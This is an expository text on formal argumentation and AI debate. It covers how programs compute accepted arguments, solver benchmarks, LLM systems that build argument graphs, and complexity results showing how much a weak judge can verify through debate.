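The requirement that a program can list all the attackers matters because being able to check any given attack doesn't guarantee being able to tell whether an argument has attackers. Andrews and San Mauro describe a graph in which $a_n$ attacks $a_m$ exactly when computer program number $m$, run on its own number, stops at step $n$. Every argument has at most one attacker, and anyone can check whether a particular $a_n$ attacks $a_m$ by running the program for $n$ steps. But $a_m$ has an attacker only if the program eventually stops, and Turing proved that no general method can decide this. A judge in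 that position can verify every objection raised but has no general way to find out whether any are missing.

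## The case for letting a program evaluate the whole graph

The hardness results for argument graphs concern deciding what follows from a given set of attacks, which a program can do instead of the judge. The judge, whether a person or a language model, can decide for two arguments at a time whether one really attacks the other, and the program then computes which arguments to accept. A longer debate requires more of these judgments, but each is no harder on a graph of 600 arguments than on a graph of six.

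A program that evaluates the whole graph also treats a short rebuttal in the middle of a long exchange the same way as a closing statement. The order of speaking makes no difference, because the result depends only on which arguments attack which. If a claim is rejected, some accepted argument attacks it, so the losing debater can find that attack, dispute it, and run the program again. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give this ability to trace and contest a verdict as the main reason their language model only constructs the framework and formal reasoning makes the decision. They argue that people cannot get faithful explanations from a language model or effectively contest its mistakes.

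### Computing the grounded extension

The program can compute the grounded extension without a clever search. For each argument, it keeps a count of the attackers it has not yet ruled out. It accepts every argument whose count is zero and rules out everything those arguments attack. Each time it rules out an argument, it lowers the counts of the arguments that one attacked, which may bring some of them to zero, and it repeats the process until nothing changes. It goes through each attack once to set up the counts and at most once more to update them, so the work grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. A graph with 601 arguments and 1,800 attacks takes a few thousand steps.

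Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, give an example from software design. Language-model agents negotiate the requirements for a self-driving car, and two of them, one speaking for safety and one for efficiency, disagree about how long the car may take to combine the data from its sensors. Their exchange becomes six arguments:

- $a_1$ (safety): allow 500 milliseconds, for a thorough check.
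- $a_2$ (efficiency): that is too slow, and the limit must be 30 milliseconds.
- $a_3$ (safety): use a fast path of 30 milliseconds and a slow path for anomalies.
- $a_4$ (efficiency): the slow path must run in the background, with a fallback.
- $a_5$ (safety): a final design that meets these conditions.
- $a_6$ (efficiency): the final design is acceptable.

A criticism attacks the proposal it criticises. A revised proposal attacks both the version it replaces and the criticism it answers. These rules give six attacks ($a_2$ on $a_1$, $a_3$ on $a_1$ and $a_2$, $a_4$ on $a_3$, $a_5$ on $a_3$ and $a_4$). There is also a seventh, $a_6$ on $a_2$, because agreeing to the final design withdraws the original complaint.

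| Round | Arguments with no attackers left | What they rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_5$, $a_6$ | $a_2$, $a_3$, $a_4$ |
| 2 | $a_1$ | nothing |

The grounded extension is $\{a_1, a_5, a_6\}$, so the program has accepted both the final design and $a_1$, the 500-millisecond proposal that the design replaced. The computation is correct, because only $a_2$ and $a_3$ attacked $a_1$ and both were defeated. The error comes from the rule for recording attacks, which connected each revision only to the version just before it. An attack from $a_5$ to $a_1$ would have prevented it. Cheng and colleagues list the accepted set as $\{a_5, a_6\}$ in some places but include $a_1$ in their step-by-step account, and they later remove $a_1$ by merging it into the final design.

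The drawback of choosing the grounded extension is that mutual attacks, like the one between the two arguments about Nixon, can leave everything that depends on them undecided. *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, by Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, discusses a graph of seven arguments. In this graph, $a$ attacks $b$, $c$ attacks $e$, $e$ attacks $d$, $d$ attacks $c$, and $g$ attacks both $e$ and itself, while $b$ and $c$ attack each other, as do $d$ and $f$. The program accepts $a$, rules out $b$ and stops, leaving the other five arguments undecided. But the graph has only one preferred extension, $\{a, c, f\}$, because $f$ attacks $d$ and so defends both itself and $c$ against it.

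Cheng and colleagues measured this loss by adding a round in which agents from separate negotiations criticised each other's proposals. This produced one or two mutual attacks in each of five case studies. On average, the number of arguments rose from 20.4 to 21.8, the grounded extension shrank from 12.4 arguments to 9.6, and the preferred extension grew to 13.4. The requirements accepted under grounded semantics then covered 78.3% of the relevant regulatory clauses, compared with 86.2% under preferred semantics with weights to choose among the extensions.

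A debate judge who has to name a winner needs some way to break such ties. The method in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) breaks them in advance. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, a model scores the credibility of each, and the more credible one attacks the other. Every attack therefore runs from a more credible item to a less credible one, so the graph can't contain a cycle and the grounded extension leaves nothing undecided. The drawback is that the credibility scores settle every head-on conflict. When two scores are equal, the method records no attack, so both of the contradictory items can end up accepted.

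### Turning acceptance into satisfiability

A judge who wants to determine credulous or skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics needs a program that can handle the hard cases. Most such programs translate the question into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for truth values that make a formula true. Engineers have tuned these solvers for decades.

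For credulous acceptance, the formula describes an admissible set. It has one variable for each argument, true if the argument is in the set, and three kinds of clauses:

- for each attack of $x$ on $y$, the clause $(\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$, so that the set has no internal attacks;
- for each attack of $y$ on $x$, the clause $(\lnot x \lor z_1 \lor \dots \lor z_k)$, where the $z$'s are all the attackers of $y$, so that the set answers the attack if it contains $x$;
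- the queried argument on its own, so that the set contains it.

In the vacation debate, the passport argument C attacks Bali (B), which attacks Alaska (A). The formula contains $(\lnot C \lor \lnot B)$, $(\lnot B \lor \lnot A)$ and $(\lnot A \lor C)$. The last clause is there because only C can defend A. Nothing attacks C, so B has no defender and its clause is just $(\lnot B)$. If the query is A, the solver sets A and C to true and B to false. If the query is B, the clauses $B$ and $\lnot B$ contradict each other, so the answer is no.

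To decide skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, a solver has to search repeatedly. It first looks for an admissible set that lacks the argument, then checks whether some larger admissible set contains both that set and the argument. If none does, the first set can be extended to a preferred extension without the argument, so the argument is not skeptically accepted. If one does, the solver rules out all subsets of the larger set as candidates and looks for another candidate. When no candidates remain, the argument is skeptically accepted.

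This works quickly on the graph in which $a$ and $b$ attack each other, both attack $c$, and $c$ attacks $d$. To check $d$, the solver might first find $\{a\}$, which grows into $\{a, d\}$. The next candidate must contain an argument outside that set, so the solver finds $\{b\}$, which grows into $\{b, d\}$. A third candidate would need an argument outside $\{a, d\}$ and an argument outside $\{b, d\}$. No admissible set has both, so five calls to the solver establish that $d$ is in every preferred extension. In the worst case the number of rounds is exponential. *A Reduct-based Approach to Skeptical Preferred Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (Bengel, Sander and Thimm, 2025) speeds up the search by going through complete extensions and simplifying the graph along the way.

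### How fast solvers are in practice

Developers of these programs compete every two years or so in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) describes the 2025 round, which used 322 argumentation frameworks of at least 100 arguments each. A solver had 1,200 seconds of processor time and 32 gigabytes of memory for each question. Its score was its average time per framework, counting 2,400 seconds whenever it reached a limit.

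The organisers' summary doesn't list the number of failures, but the averages give an upper bound. Each framework that hit a limit counts as 2,400 seconds, and the others can't count as less than zero, so the share that hit a limit is at most the average divided by 2,400. For credulous acceptance under complete semantics, the best average was 88.2 seconds, so at most 3.7% of the 322 frameworks hit a limit, or 11. For skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, the best average was 127.2 seconds, so at most 5.3% did, or 17.

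| Question | Best solver | Average (seconds) | Share that hit a limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, stable | Fudge | 72.9 | 3.0% |
| Credulous, complete | mu-toksia | 88.2 | 3.7% |
| Skeptical, stable | Fudge | 103.2 | 4.3% |
| Skeptical, preferred | mu-toksia | 127.2 | 5.3% |
| Credulous, semi-stable | mu-toksia | 136.6 | 5.7% |
| Skeptical, semi-stable | Scallop | 173.0 | 7.2% |
| Finding the ideal extension | Fudge | 200.1 | 8.3% |

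The complexity classes predict these times only loosely. Skeptical preferred acceptance is one level above credulous acceptance in the polynomial hierarchy but took only about 44% longer. Ideal semantics, which is in a lower class than skeptical preferred acceptance, took longest, although the task there was to find a whole extension rather than decide whether one argument is accepted.

Wallner (2026) announced the final results in *ICCMA 2025* on 11 February 2026 and described them as slightly updated since they were first presented at a conference in November. All seven scores in the table are the same in the final ranking, ICCMA's *Results and Data*, which adds some results the organisers had postponed.

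Solvers can also be wrong. In a separate track, where the framework changes between questions as it would during a live debate, two solvers gave different answers on one instance of skeptical preferred acceptance. Scallop's average time for that problem is about 230 seconds in the organisers' slides and about 2,349 seconds in the final ranking, where a note says the average includes a diverging result. In the main track, the organisers required evidence for many answers to guard against errors. A solver that answered yes to a credulous question had to print an admissible set containing the argument, which another program could check.

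The organisers took the benchmarks from generators that build random networks of several standard types, translations of planning problems, and similar sources, not from debates. They excluded every graph with fewer than 100 arguments and never asked about an argument that nothing attacks. The negotiation graphs of Cheng and colleagues have about 20 arguments each, so a program can check all of a graph's roughly one million subsets one by one. For debates of that size, the competition probably overstates the difficulty. Its track on frameworks that construct arguments from rules gives a further hint. One new set of benchmarks in that track was crafted to be hard, and another imitated a real application. The organisers labelled the realistic set computationally simple for the competition's questions.

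### Systems that compute a verdict from models' arguments

Since 2025, several research groups have built systems in which language models write the arguments and a fixed procedure computes the result. Many of these systems use a tree with the disputed claim at the root, and replace acceptance with a strength between 0 and 1. Using strengths addresses the complaint that Dung's graphs can't represent weak evidence.

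In the version that Freedman and colleagues' system uses, each argument starts with a base strength $\beta$, usually a model's estimate. The program first computes

$$g = \prod_{\text{attackers}} (1 - v) \;-\; \prod_{\text{supporters}} (1 - v)$$

where $v$ is the final strength of each attacker or supporter, and an empty product counts as 1. If $g$ is positive, the strength rises to $\beta + (1-\beta)g$. If it is negative, the strength falls to $\beta(1+g)$. A claim that starts at 0.5, with one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.5, has $g = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and ends at 0.65. The program starts at the leaves and visits each argument once, so it needs no search.

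Other systems differ in who writes and weighs the arguments. *MArgE* (2025) combines short arguments from several different models, each marked as agreeing or disagreeing with the claim. In *ART* (2026), a judge model compares the arguments under a claim two at a time, in a tournament, and the system carries the outcomes up the tree to the root. This comes close to the ideal, in which the judge makes only local judgments. *ARGORA* (2026) departs from that ideal because a separate judge model reads a summary of the discussion without seeing the graph, and the system can override the computed result to match that judge's verdict.

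Han and colleagues tested whether such computation improves accuracy on 2,186 yes-or-no questions drawn from six collections of human debates, including Oxford-style debates, Supreme Court arguments and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. A language model that read each debate and answered directly was right 74.4% of the time. Freedman and colleagues' method reached about 65% on the same questions. Han and colleagues' own method, which has a model argue from the perspective of each real speaker and weighs the attacks and supports separately, reached 78.4%.

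Most of that last figure comes from a second model rather than from the argumentation. This model is built to score fixed answer options and was right 77.0% of the time on its own, and the method takes the root claim's starting strength from it. When Han and colleagues set the starting strength to a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.7%, about what the language model achieved by reading the debate. The computation corrected errors mainly where the second model was unsure. Where that model's confidence was 0.8 or higher, the computation fixed 25 errors and introduced 33.

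Some evidence still supports handing the computation to a program. When a language model received the same graph with all the weights and starting strengths, it reached 75.1%, about three points below the program. The arithmetic can also change a verdict. In one debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour won over more of the audience, but the second model gave this outcome a probability of only 0.385. The arguments raised the strength to 0.526, above the threshold of 0.5. Without two of them, which rebutted speakers on the other side, it would have been 0.492. But the correct answer in most of these collections is who won, and an audience or a court can pick the weaker case, so these results do not show that the method finds the truth.

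Some systems use Dung's semantics directly. In *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), three model instances interpret the same business records, one focused on client relationships, one on risk and one on finance. For each question, the instances propose answers and attack one another's proposals, and a program computes the grounded extension. Over four questions, the models produced graphs with zero, two, three and six attacks. In the graph with six, every proposal attacked every other, so the extension was empty and the system presented all three answers as an unresolved disagreement. Sadowski and Chudziak do not claim that the results are better than those of simpler methods, and they concede that with three proposals a simple rule of thumb would often give the same outcome.

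Cheng and colleagues compared their system with a version that merged the agents' proposals by weighted priority and computed no semantics. Three independent raters gave the argumentation version 4.32 out of 5 for how well it justified its decisions, against 3.07 for the other. The raters saw the graph and its explanations for the argumentation version but only the final list for the other, so some advantage was to be expected. The argumentation version covered fewer regulatory clauses, 84.7% against 98.2%, because it discards proposals that nobody defended. The claim that results are easy to inspect held only in part, since the program could reconstruct the complete history of just 40.9% of the accepted requirements on average, and 19% in the self-driving case.

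### Wrong attacks

A program can't detect that an attack is wrong. In the sensor dispute, the attack of $a_6$ on $a_2$ assumes that agreeing to the final design means dropping the original complaint. If the judge rejects that interpretation and deletes the attack, the program accepts the complaint instead of the 500-millisecond proposal. Deleting the attack of $a_3$ on $a_2$ would change nothing. A judge who looks at each local judgment separately can't tell which ones affect the result.

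Missing attacks are just as damaging, because all four of Dung's semantics accept an argument that nothing attacks. Failing to record an objection therefore has the same effect as conceding the argument. Looking for every attack takes a lot of work, because 40 arguments form 1,560 ordered pairs. Sadowski and Chudziak estimate that with ten participants and a separate check for each pair, one question would take 101 calls to a language model, 90 of them to look for attacks. Computing the extension would take very little work by comparison.

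The judge can leave out doubtful attacks, but then has to choose a confidence threshold. Cheng and colleagues asked a model to look for conflicts between separate negotiations and kept only those it reported with confidence of at least 0.85. No conflict met that threshold in any run. At a threshold of 0.50, the model added 18 attacks in the self-driving case and nine in a bookkeeping case, which created cycles and made the grounded and preferred results differ. So the threshold helps determine which requirements are accepted, even though it has nothing to do with the dispute.

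Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that systems of this type compute verdicts without checking whether each link is really an attack or a support. They tested a language model's ability to check 112 human-annotated graphs. In each graph they planted a defect, such as a missing field, a link to an argument that doesn't exist, or a circle of supports. The model found between 93% and 100% of each kind of defect in all three runs. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and on 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. Some of its false objections came from mistaking a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, which reverses the meaning of an arrow in a graph of attacks.

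Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks first, because an ordinary program catches all the planted defects in about a millisecond. Next, a solver would flag any graph whose own main claim is defeated, since that may mean someone wrote the graph down wrongly. They have not yet built this step. A language model would then review the meaning of the links, models would debate the uncertain cases, and a human would handle whatever remains. No exact tool can tell whether one English sentence undermines another, so a fallible model or person still has to judge that.

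Defenders of the approach can answer that any judge has to make these decisions. Someone who reads a transcript and names a winner has also judged the attacks, but leaves no record that others could check. This reply is good on record-keeping but weaker on robustness, because a reader who finds a conclusion absurd can reconsider, whereas the program will accept an abandoned proposal without reconsidering.

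### Doubtful attacks

The judge can mark some attacks as uncertain instead of deciding yes or no on each one. Baumeister and colleagues call the result an incomplete argumentation framework. A completion is an ordinary framework in which each uncertain item is either included or left out, so ten uncertain attacks give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ completions. An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. In the seven-argument graph, suppose the judge doubts only the attack of $f$ on $d$. The preferred extension is $\{a, c, f\}$ if the attack holds and $\{a\}$ if it doesn't. So $a$ is necessarily accepted, while $c$ and $f$ are only possibly accepted.

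This makes acceptance harder to decide in five of the eight cases below. Skeptical acceptance under complete semantics behaves exactly like the grounded row.

| Question about the argument | All attacks certain | Possibly accepted | Necessarily accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Credulous (complete, preferred, stable) | NP-complete | NP-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete |
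| Skeptical, stable | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Skeptical, preferred | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_3^P$-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete |

The pattern follows from the wording of the questions. "Is there a completion with an extension that contains the argument?" is a single search, because a solver can look for the completion and the extension together. "Does every completion have such an extension?" is a level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because it alternates between "every" and "there is".

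The grounded row matters most, since the main reason to choose the grounded extension was that it is quick to compute. A small change to the standard translation from SAT shows why this advantage disappears. Instead of having $y$ and $\bar{y}$ attack each other, let only $y$ attack $\bar{y}$, and add an argument $s$ that may or may not attack $y$. If $s$ attacks $y$, the program rules out $y$ and accepts $\bar{y}$. Otherwise, it accepts $y$ and rules out $\bar{y}$. Settling the doubtful attacks therefore amounts to choosing truth values, and the program accepts $\varphi$, the claim that the formula is true, exactly when those values satisfy the formula. For the formula with four variables and three clauses, the grounded extension contains $\varphi$ in ten of the sixteen completions. None of the sixteen has a cycle, so each is easy to evaluate, and the difficulty comes entirely from their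 number.

When few attacks are in doubt, a program can evaluate every completion, since 1,024 small graphs take it almost no time. For larger problems, Baumeister and colleagues turned possible and necessary acceptance into SAT problems, with one solver call for questions on the first level of the polynomial hierarchy and repeated calls for the others, and found the method effective in extensive tests. If a claim is accepted in every completion, the judge doesn't need to resolve any of the doubtful attacks.

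### Supporting arguments

Debaters spend much of their time supporting their own claims, but Dung's graphs have no arrow for support. Bipolar frameworks add this second kind of arrow. Karamlou, Čyras and Toni (2019) note in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Bipolar Argumentation* that researchers interpret support in several ways and define the semantics differently, so the difficulty of the problem depends on the definition chosen.

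*On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) covers two common interpretations of support. If $x$ supports $y$ deductively, then accepting $x$ means accepting $y$. If $x$ is necessary for $y$, then one can accept $y$ only after accepting $x$. Either way, a program can replace supports with extra attacks. Suppose Alice supports her passport objection with E, that the passport office has a two-month backlog, and Bob replies to the objection that expedited service takes two weeks. On the deductive reading, E guarantees that the passport will be late, so Bob's reply also attacks E. On the necessary reading, Bob's reply does not attack E, but anything that attacks E also attacks the passport objection. The extra attacks are quick to compute, and the result is an ordinary framework whose grounded extension is still easy to find. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured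 Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) likewise defines deductive support through a derived attack relation.

Other definitions do not allow this shortcut. *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) keeps the support arrows and requires that an extension containing an argument contain everything it supports. The paper defines the grounded extension as the arguments common to all complete extensions. Deciding whether an argument belongs to it is then DP-complete. DP is the class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question, such as whether one formula is satisfiable and another is not.

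Their smallest example has three arguments: $x$ attacks $y$, and $z$ supports $y$. Suppose $x$ is a stamp showing a man was in Paris, $y$ is the claim that he was in Rome, and $z$ is a witness who saw him in Rome. Nothing attacks $x$ or $z$, so a complete extension must contain both. Because $z$ supports $y$, an extension containing $z$ must also contain $y$. But $x$ attacks $y$, so no complete extension exists and the program accepts nothing. The round-by-round method fails here because an argument without attackers is no longer safe to accept. If we replace the support with an additional attack from $x$ on $z$, the program accepts the stamp and rejects the witness.

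## The case for showing the judge a single path

A program can evaluate a debate graph only after someone has written it down. Nobody can write down the tree of possible debates, which Irving and colleagues regard as the full reason for an answer. They propose that two strong debaters, each trying to win, choose one path through the tree, and that the judge read only that path. They argue that the path is evidence about the rest of the tree, even though it does not contain the whole reason.

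### What one path reveals about the tree

Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, and a beginner cannot evaluate those. But a beginner can check that the players follow the rules and can count the score at the end. If two strong players continue from some position and Black wins, the beginner learns something about the position from that one game.

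A debate with eight statements, four by each side, and ten possible replies at every turn has $10^8$, or 100 million, possible lines. A strategy for Alice fixes one statement at each of her turns but has to provide for everything Bob might say, so it covers $10^4$, or 10,000, lines. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, define a strategy this way, as a subtree, and observe that a strategy for one player and a strategy for the other share exactly one path, which is the path the judge reads.

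If Alice has a winning strategy and follows it, she wins on all 10,000 lines, whichever one Bob's replies lead to. The judge sees only one win and has to infer from it that a winning strategy exists, and that inference depends on how well Bob played. Suppose Alice's answer is false and exactly one of Bob's ten possible first replies refutes it. If Bob picks a reply at random, he misses the refutation nine times out of ten, and the judge sees Alice win with a false answer. If Bob always finds the best reply, this never happens. A judge who reads a transcript in which Alice wins can't tell from the text whether Bob chose his replies at random or always found the best one.

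Some questions need only a very short path. If the judge can compare any two vacation destinations, two statements are enough to find the best of a thousand. Alice loses if she names anything but the best, because Bob then names a better one and the judge only has to compare the two.

A judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop a debate. The judge may feel sure that Bali is right after Bob proposes it, and equally sure that it is wrong after Alice mentions the passport. In Irving and colleagues' game, the debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Some questions won't reach that point within the limit on statements, so a debater can claim that the question would take too long to resolve and then prove it by playing the game. If the limit is 100 moves, Alice announces that the game will last longer and plays to delay, while Bob tries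 to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim was false.

### Why switching arguments loses

After Bob proposes Bali, Alice could say that, on reflection, Hawaii is best. Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alice's claim that Alaska was best, and she has given up defending that claim.

Requiring Alice to commit to her statements keeps the debate to one path. Suppose her answer is false and Bob has a winning strategy. If she could go back and try something else each time she lost, Bob would have to beat every combination of statements she could make, which means playing out all 10,000 lines of his strategy in front of the judge. Because she can't go back, he has to play out only one.

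Irving and colleagues concede that a single path would be unnatural in a debate between people, who learn from one another as they talk. They have in mind debaters that have finished training and already use the best arguments available. With weaker debaters, a single path can lead the judge to the wrong verdict, because a debater who defends a true answer with a bad argument loses.

Commitment also helps when the judge does not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8. By calling it the first mistake, she accepts everything before it, so she can't reject earlier statements that Bob cites in the lemma's defence. The dispute shrinks to whether one conclusion follows from a few agreed premises. A judge may be able to check that without knowing what the words mean, although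 Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and leave the question to experiment.

A related rule is that a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the other side's case to win. In competitive debating, a team loses ground for every argument it leaves unanswered, so debates branch and speakers rush. Under this rule, each side can go straight to the weakest point of the other's case. Judges may find the rule hard to accept. If Bob makes one moving argument and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still want to believe the moving one.

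The rule also works poorly for cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, where a flaw in one piece does little harm to the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only if that confidence was overstated. They expect this will need testing, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

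### Long computations as short paths

Some arguments seem too long to fit on one path because each step depends on the one before it. Irving and colleagues show how to shorten many of them by repeated halving. Their example is counting the primes below some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, because correct halves would add up to the correct total. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left.

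There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims that there are seven and that four of them are below 8.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower part | Implied count for the upper part | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 (0 to 7) | 3 (8 to 15) | the upper part |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 (8 to 11) | 2 (12 to 15) | the upper part |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 (12 and 13) | 1 (14 and 15) | the upper part |
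| 14 and 15 | 1 | 0 (14) | 1 (15) | the upper part |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. She could have chosen a different number, but she had to call some composite number prime. There are about $10^{30}$ numbers below $2^{100}$, and the same debate over them takes 100 rounds. The judge does one subtraction per round and checks one number at the end.

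The same method works for a simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The method breaks down when the simulation includes random events. Alice can then choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is very improbable, as if a coin had landed heads a thousand times in a row, and Bob has no faulty step to point to. Irving and colleagues could not find a natural protocol for this case and left the problem open.

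### Why optimal play reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues study how much debate can do in principle by replacing the judge with a polynomial-time program and assuming that both debaters play perfectly. Each statement adds a "there is" or a "for every" to the question the judge can settle. One statement by Alice is enough for any problem in NP, because she can state the witness. If Bob may reply, Alice's statement has to win against every possible reply, and the judge can settle problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

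The acceptance problems for finite graphs all need very short debates:

| Statements before the judge checks | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Is the argument in the grounded extension? |
| Alice | NP | Is it in some preferred extension? |
| Bob | coNP | Is it in every stable extension? |
| Alice, then Bob | $\Sigma_2^P$ | Is it in some semi-stable extension? |
| Bob, then Alice | $\Pi_2^P$ | Is it in every preferred extension? |
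| As many as a polynomial in the question's length | PSPACE | Does the first player win turn-limited Go? |

Ideal semantics, whose complexity class lies between the first and second levels of the polynomial hierarchy, also needs only two statements. So a polynomial-time judge can decide all of these problems through debate, which can also handle much harder ones. The result does not extend to infinite graphs, where an argument may have no finite defence.

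Debates with polynomially many statements correspond exactly to PSPACE partly because a program with little memory can work out who wins under perfect play. It can go through the lines one at a time, storing only the current line and a few notes on the results so far. For the debate with 100 million lines, it has to store only eight statements and those notes.

Conversely, debaters can settle any problem that a program solves in polynomial memory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the argument. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has only $2^{1000}$ possible memory states, so it either stops within that many steps or repeats itself forever. To support her claim that the program stops with the answer "yes", Alice writes out its memory at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this on the chosen half.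 After about 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks that step.

Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no mistakes. Under those assumptions, a weak judge does not limit the difficulty of the questions a debate can settle.

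Most of this mathematics predates AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined machines that alternate between "some choice leads to acceptance" and "every choice leads to acceptance". They proved that these machines solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in polynomial memory. A debate has the same structure, with each debater making one kind of choice.

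Complexity theorists have also studied refereed games, in which two opponents each exchange private messages with a referee. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, these games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if each opponent takes one turn and both move at the same time. With polynomially many turns they reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$, which contains PSPACE. Privacy may therefore make the referee stronger, because a liar who can't hear the other conversation has trouble staying consistent with it. In AI debate, each side sees everything the other says. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also counts work on delegating computation, in which a client gives a task to several competing providers, as a precursor.

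### A short debate about skeptical acceptance

Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is the hardest of the problems that Dung's own semantics raise for a judge. The following protocol is a worked example that follows from the definitions, not a published method. It relies on this fact:

*An argument $a$ belongs to every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set $S$ lies inside some admissible set $T$ that contains $a$.*

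Suppose $a$ belongs to every preferred extension, and take any admissible set $S$. Every admissible set is part of some preferred extension, so some preferred extension $T$ contains $S$. Since $T$ is admissible and contains $a$, $S$ lies inside an admissible set containing $a$. Conversely, suppose every admissible set lies inside an admissible set containing $a$, and take any preferred extension $E$. Since $E$ is admissible, some admissible set $T$ contains both $E$ and $a$. No admissible set strictly contains $E$, so $T = E$ and $E$ contains $a$.

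Alice claims that $a$ is in every preferred extension and Bob denies it. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Bob names a set $S$, which he says is admissible and can't grow into an admissible set containing $a$.
2. Alice either points to a defect in $S$ or names a set $T$.
3. If Alice named $T$, Bob points to a defect in it.
4. If the alleged defect is an unanswered attack, the debater who named the set may name a member that answers it.
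5. The judge checks the alleged defect and nothing else. If it is real, the debater who pointed to it wins, and otherwise the other debater wins.

A set has a defect if one member attacks another, or if some argument $b$ attacks a member and no member attacks $b$. $T$ also has a defect if it omits $a$ or a member of $S$. The judge settles an alleged unanswered attack on a member $x$ by deciding whether $b$ attacks $x$ and whether the named defender attacks $b$. The judge settles an alleged internal attack by deciding whether the one member attacks the other. For everything else, the judge only checks whether a name is on a list.

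The protocol is correct if whoever is right can always win. Suppose $a$ is in every preferred extension, so Alice is right. If Bob names a set that is not admissible, Alice points to its defect, and no defender that Bob names can pass the check, because none exists. If Bob names an admissible set, Alice names the $T$ that the fact guarantees. This $T$ has no defect, so she can refute any accusation by naming a defender or by letting the judge see that the accusation is false.

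If $a$ is not in every preferred extension, Bob names a preferred extension that lacks $a$. Alice can't find a real defect in it, because it is admissible. She can instead name a set $T$. If $T$ contains $a$ and the whole extension, it strictly contains a preferred extension, so it is not admissible and Bob can point to the defect. If $T$ leaves out $a$ or a member of the extension, he points to the omission.

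For example, in the 13-argument graph from the hardness proof, after the change to its third clause, $\varphi$ is missing from one preferred extension, $\{\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2\}$. Suppose Alice claims that $\varphi$ is skeptically accepted. Bob names $\{\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2\}$, and Alice answers with $\{\bar{y}_1, \bar{y}_2, z_3, \bar{z}_4, \varphi\}$. Bob points out that the clause argument $c_3$ attacks $\varphi$. Alice must now name a member of her set that attacks $c_3$, but the only arguments that do are $y_2$, $\bar{z}_3$ and $z_4$. None of them is in her set, so the judge sees that any member she names fails.

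In the protocol, nobody has to confirm that Bob's set is maximal, which was the slow part for a judge working alone. Instead, Alice names one enlargement she thinks will survive, and she loses if it fails. If she could try again, the judge might still have to go through every choice for the $z$ variables.

The debate can also be far shorter than a dispute in the argument game that Dunne and Bench-Capon studied, because the debaters name whole sets instead of one argument per move. It ends after at most four moves, although a single move may list hundreds of arguments. There are precedents for settling this question through a dispute. *On sceptical vs credulous acceptance for abstract argument systems* formally connects proving that an argument is in every preferred extension with proving that an argument is in at least one. Earlier researchers had designed dialogues for the second task.

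Alice and Bob name particular arguments, and the judge can decide whether one attacks another by reading the two. The judge therefore doesn't need a written graph for any of this.

### How little the judge has to read

Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that the judge does not need to follow even a single path from start to finish. In a debate of 100 statements, a judge who could understand only three consecutive statements at a time could in theory still reach the right verdict, much as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move.

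Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how few bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The judge and both debaters know a yes-or-no function $f$, and both debaters see an input of $n$ bits. The debaters take turns writing bits on a transcript, one arguing that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1. The judge follows a fixed rule that reads single bits of the input or the transcript and can choose each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of $f$ is the smallest number of bits the judge can read under a rule that always lets the honest debater win.

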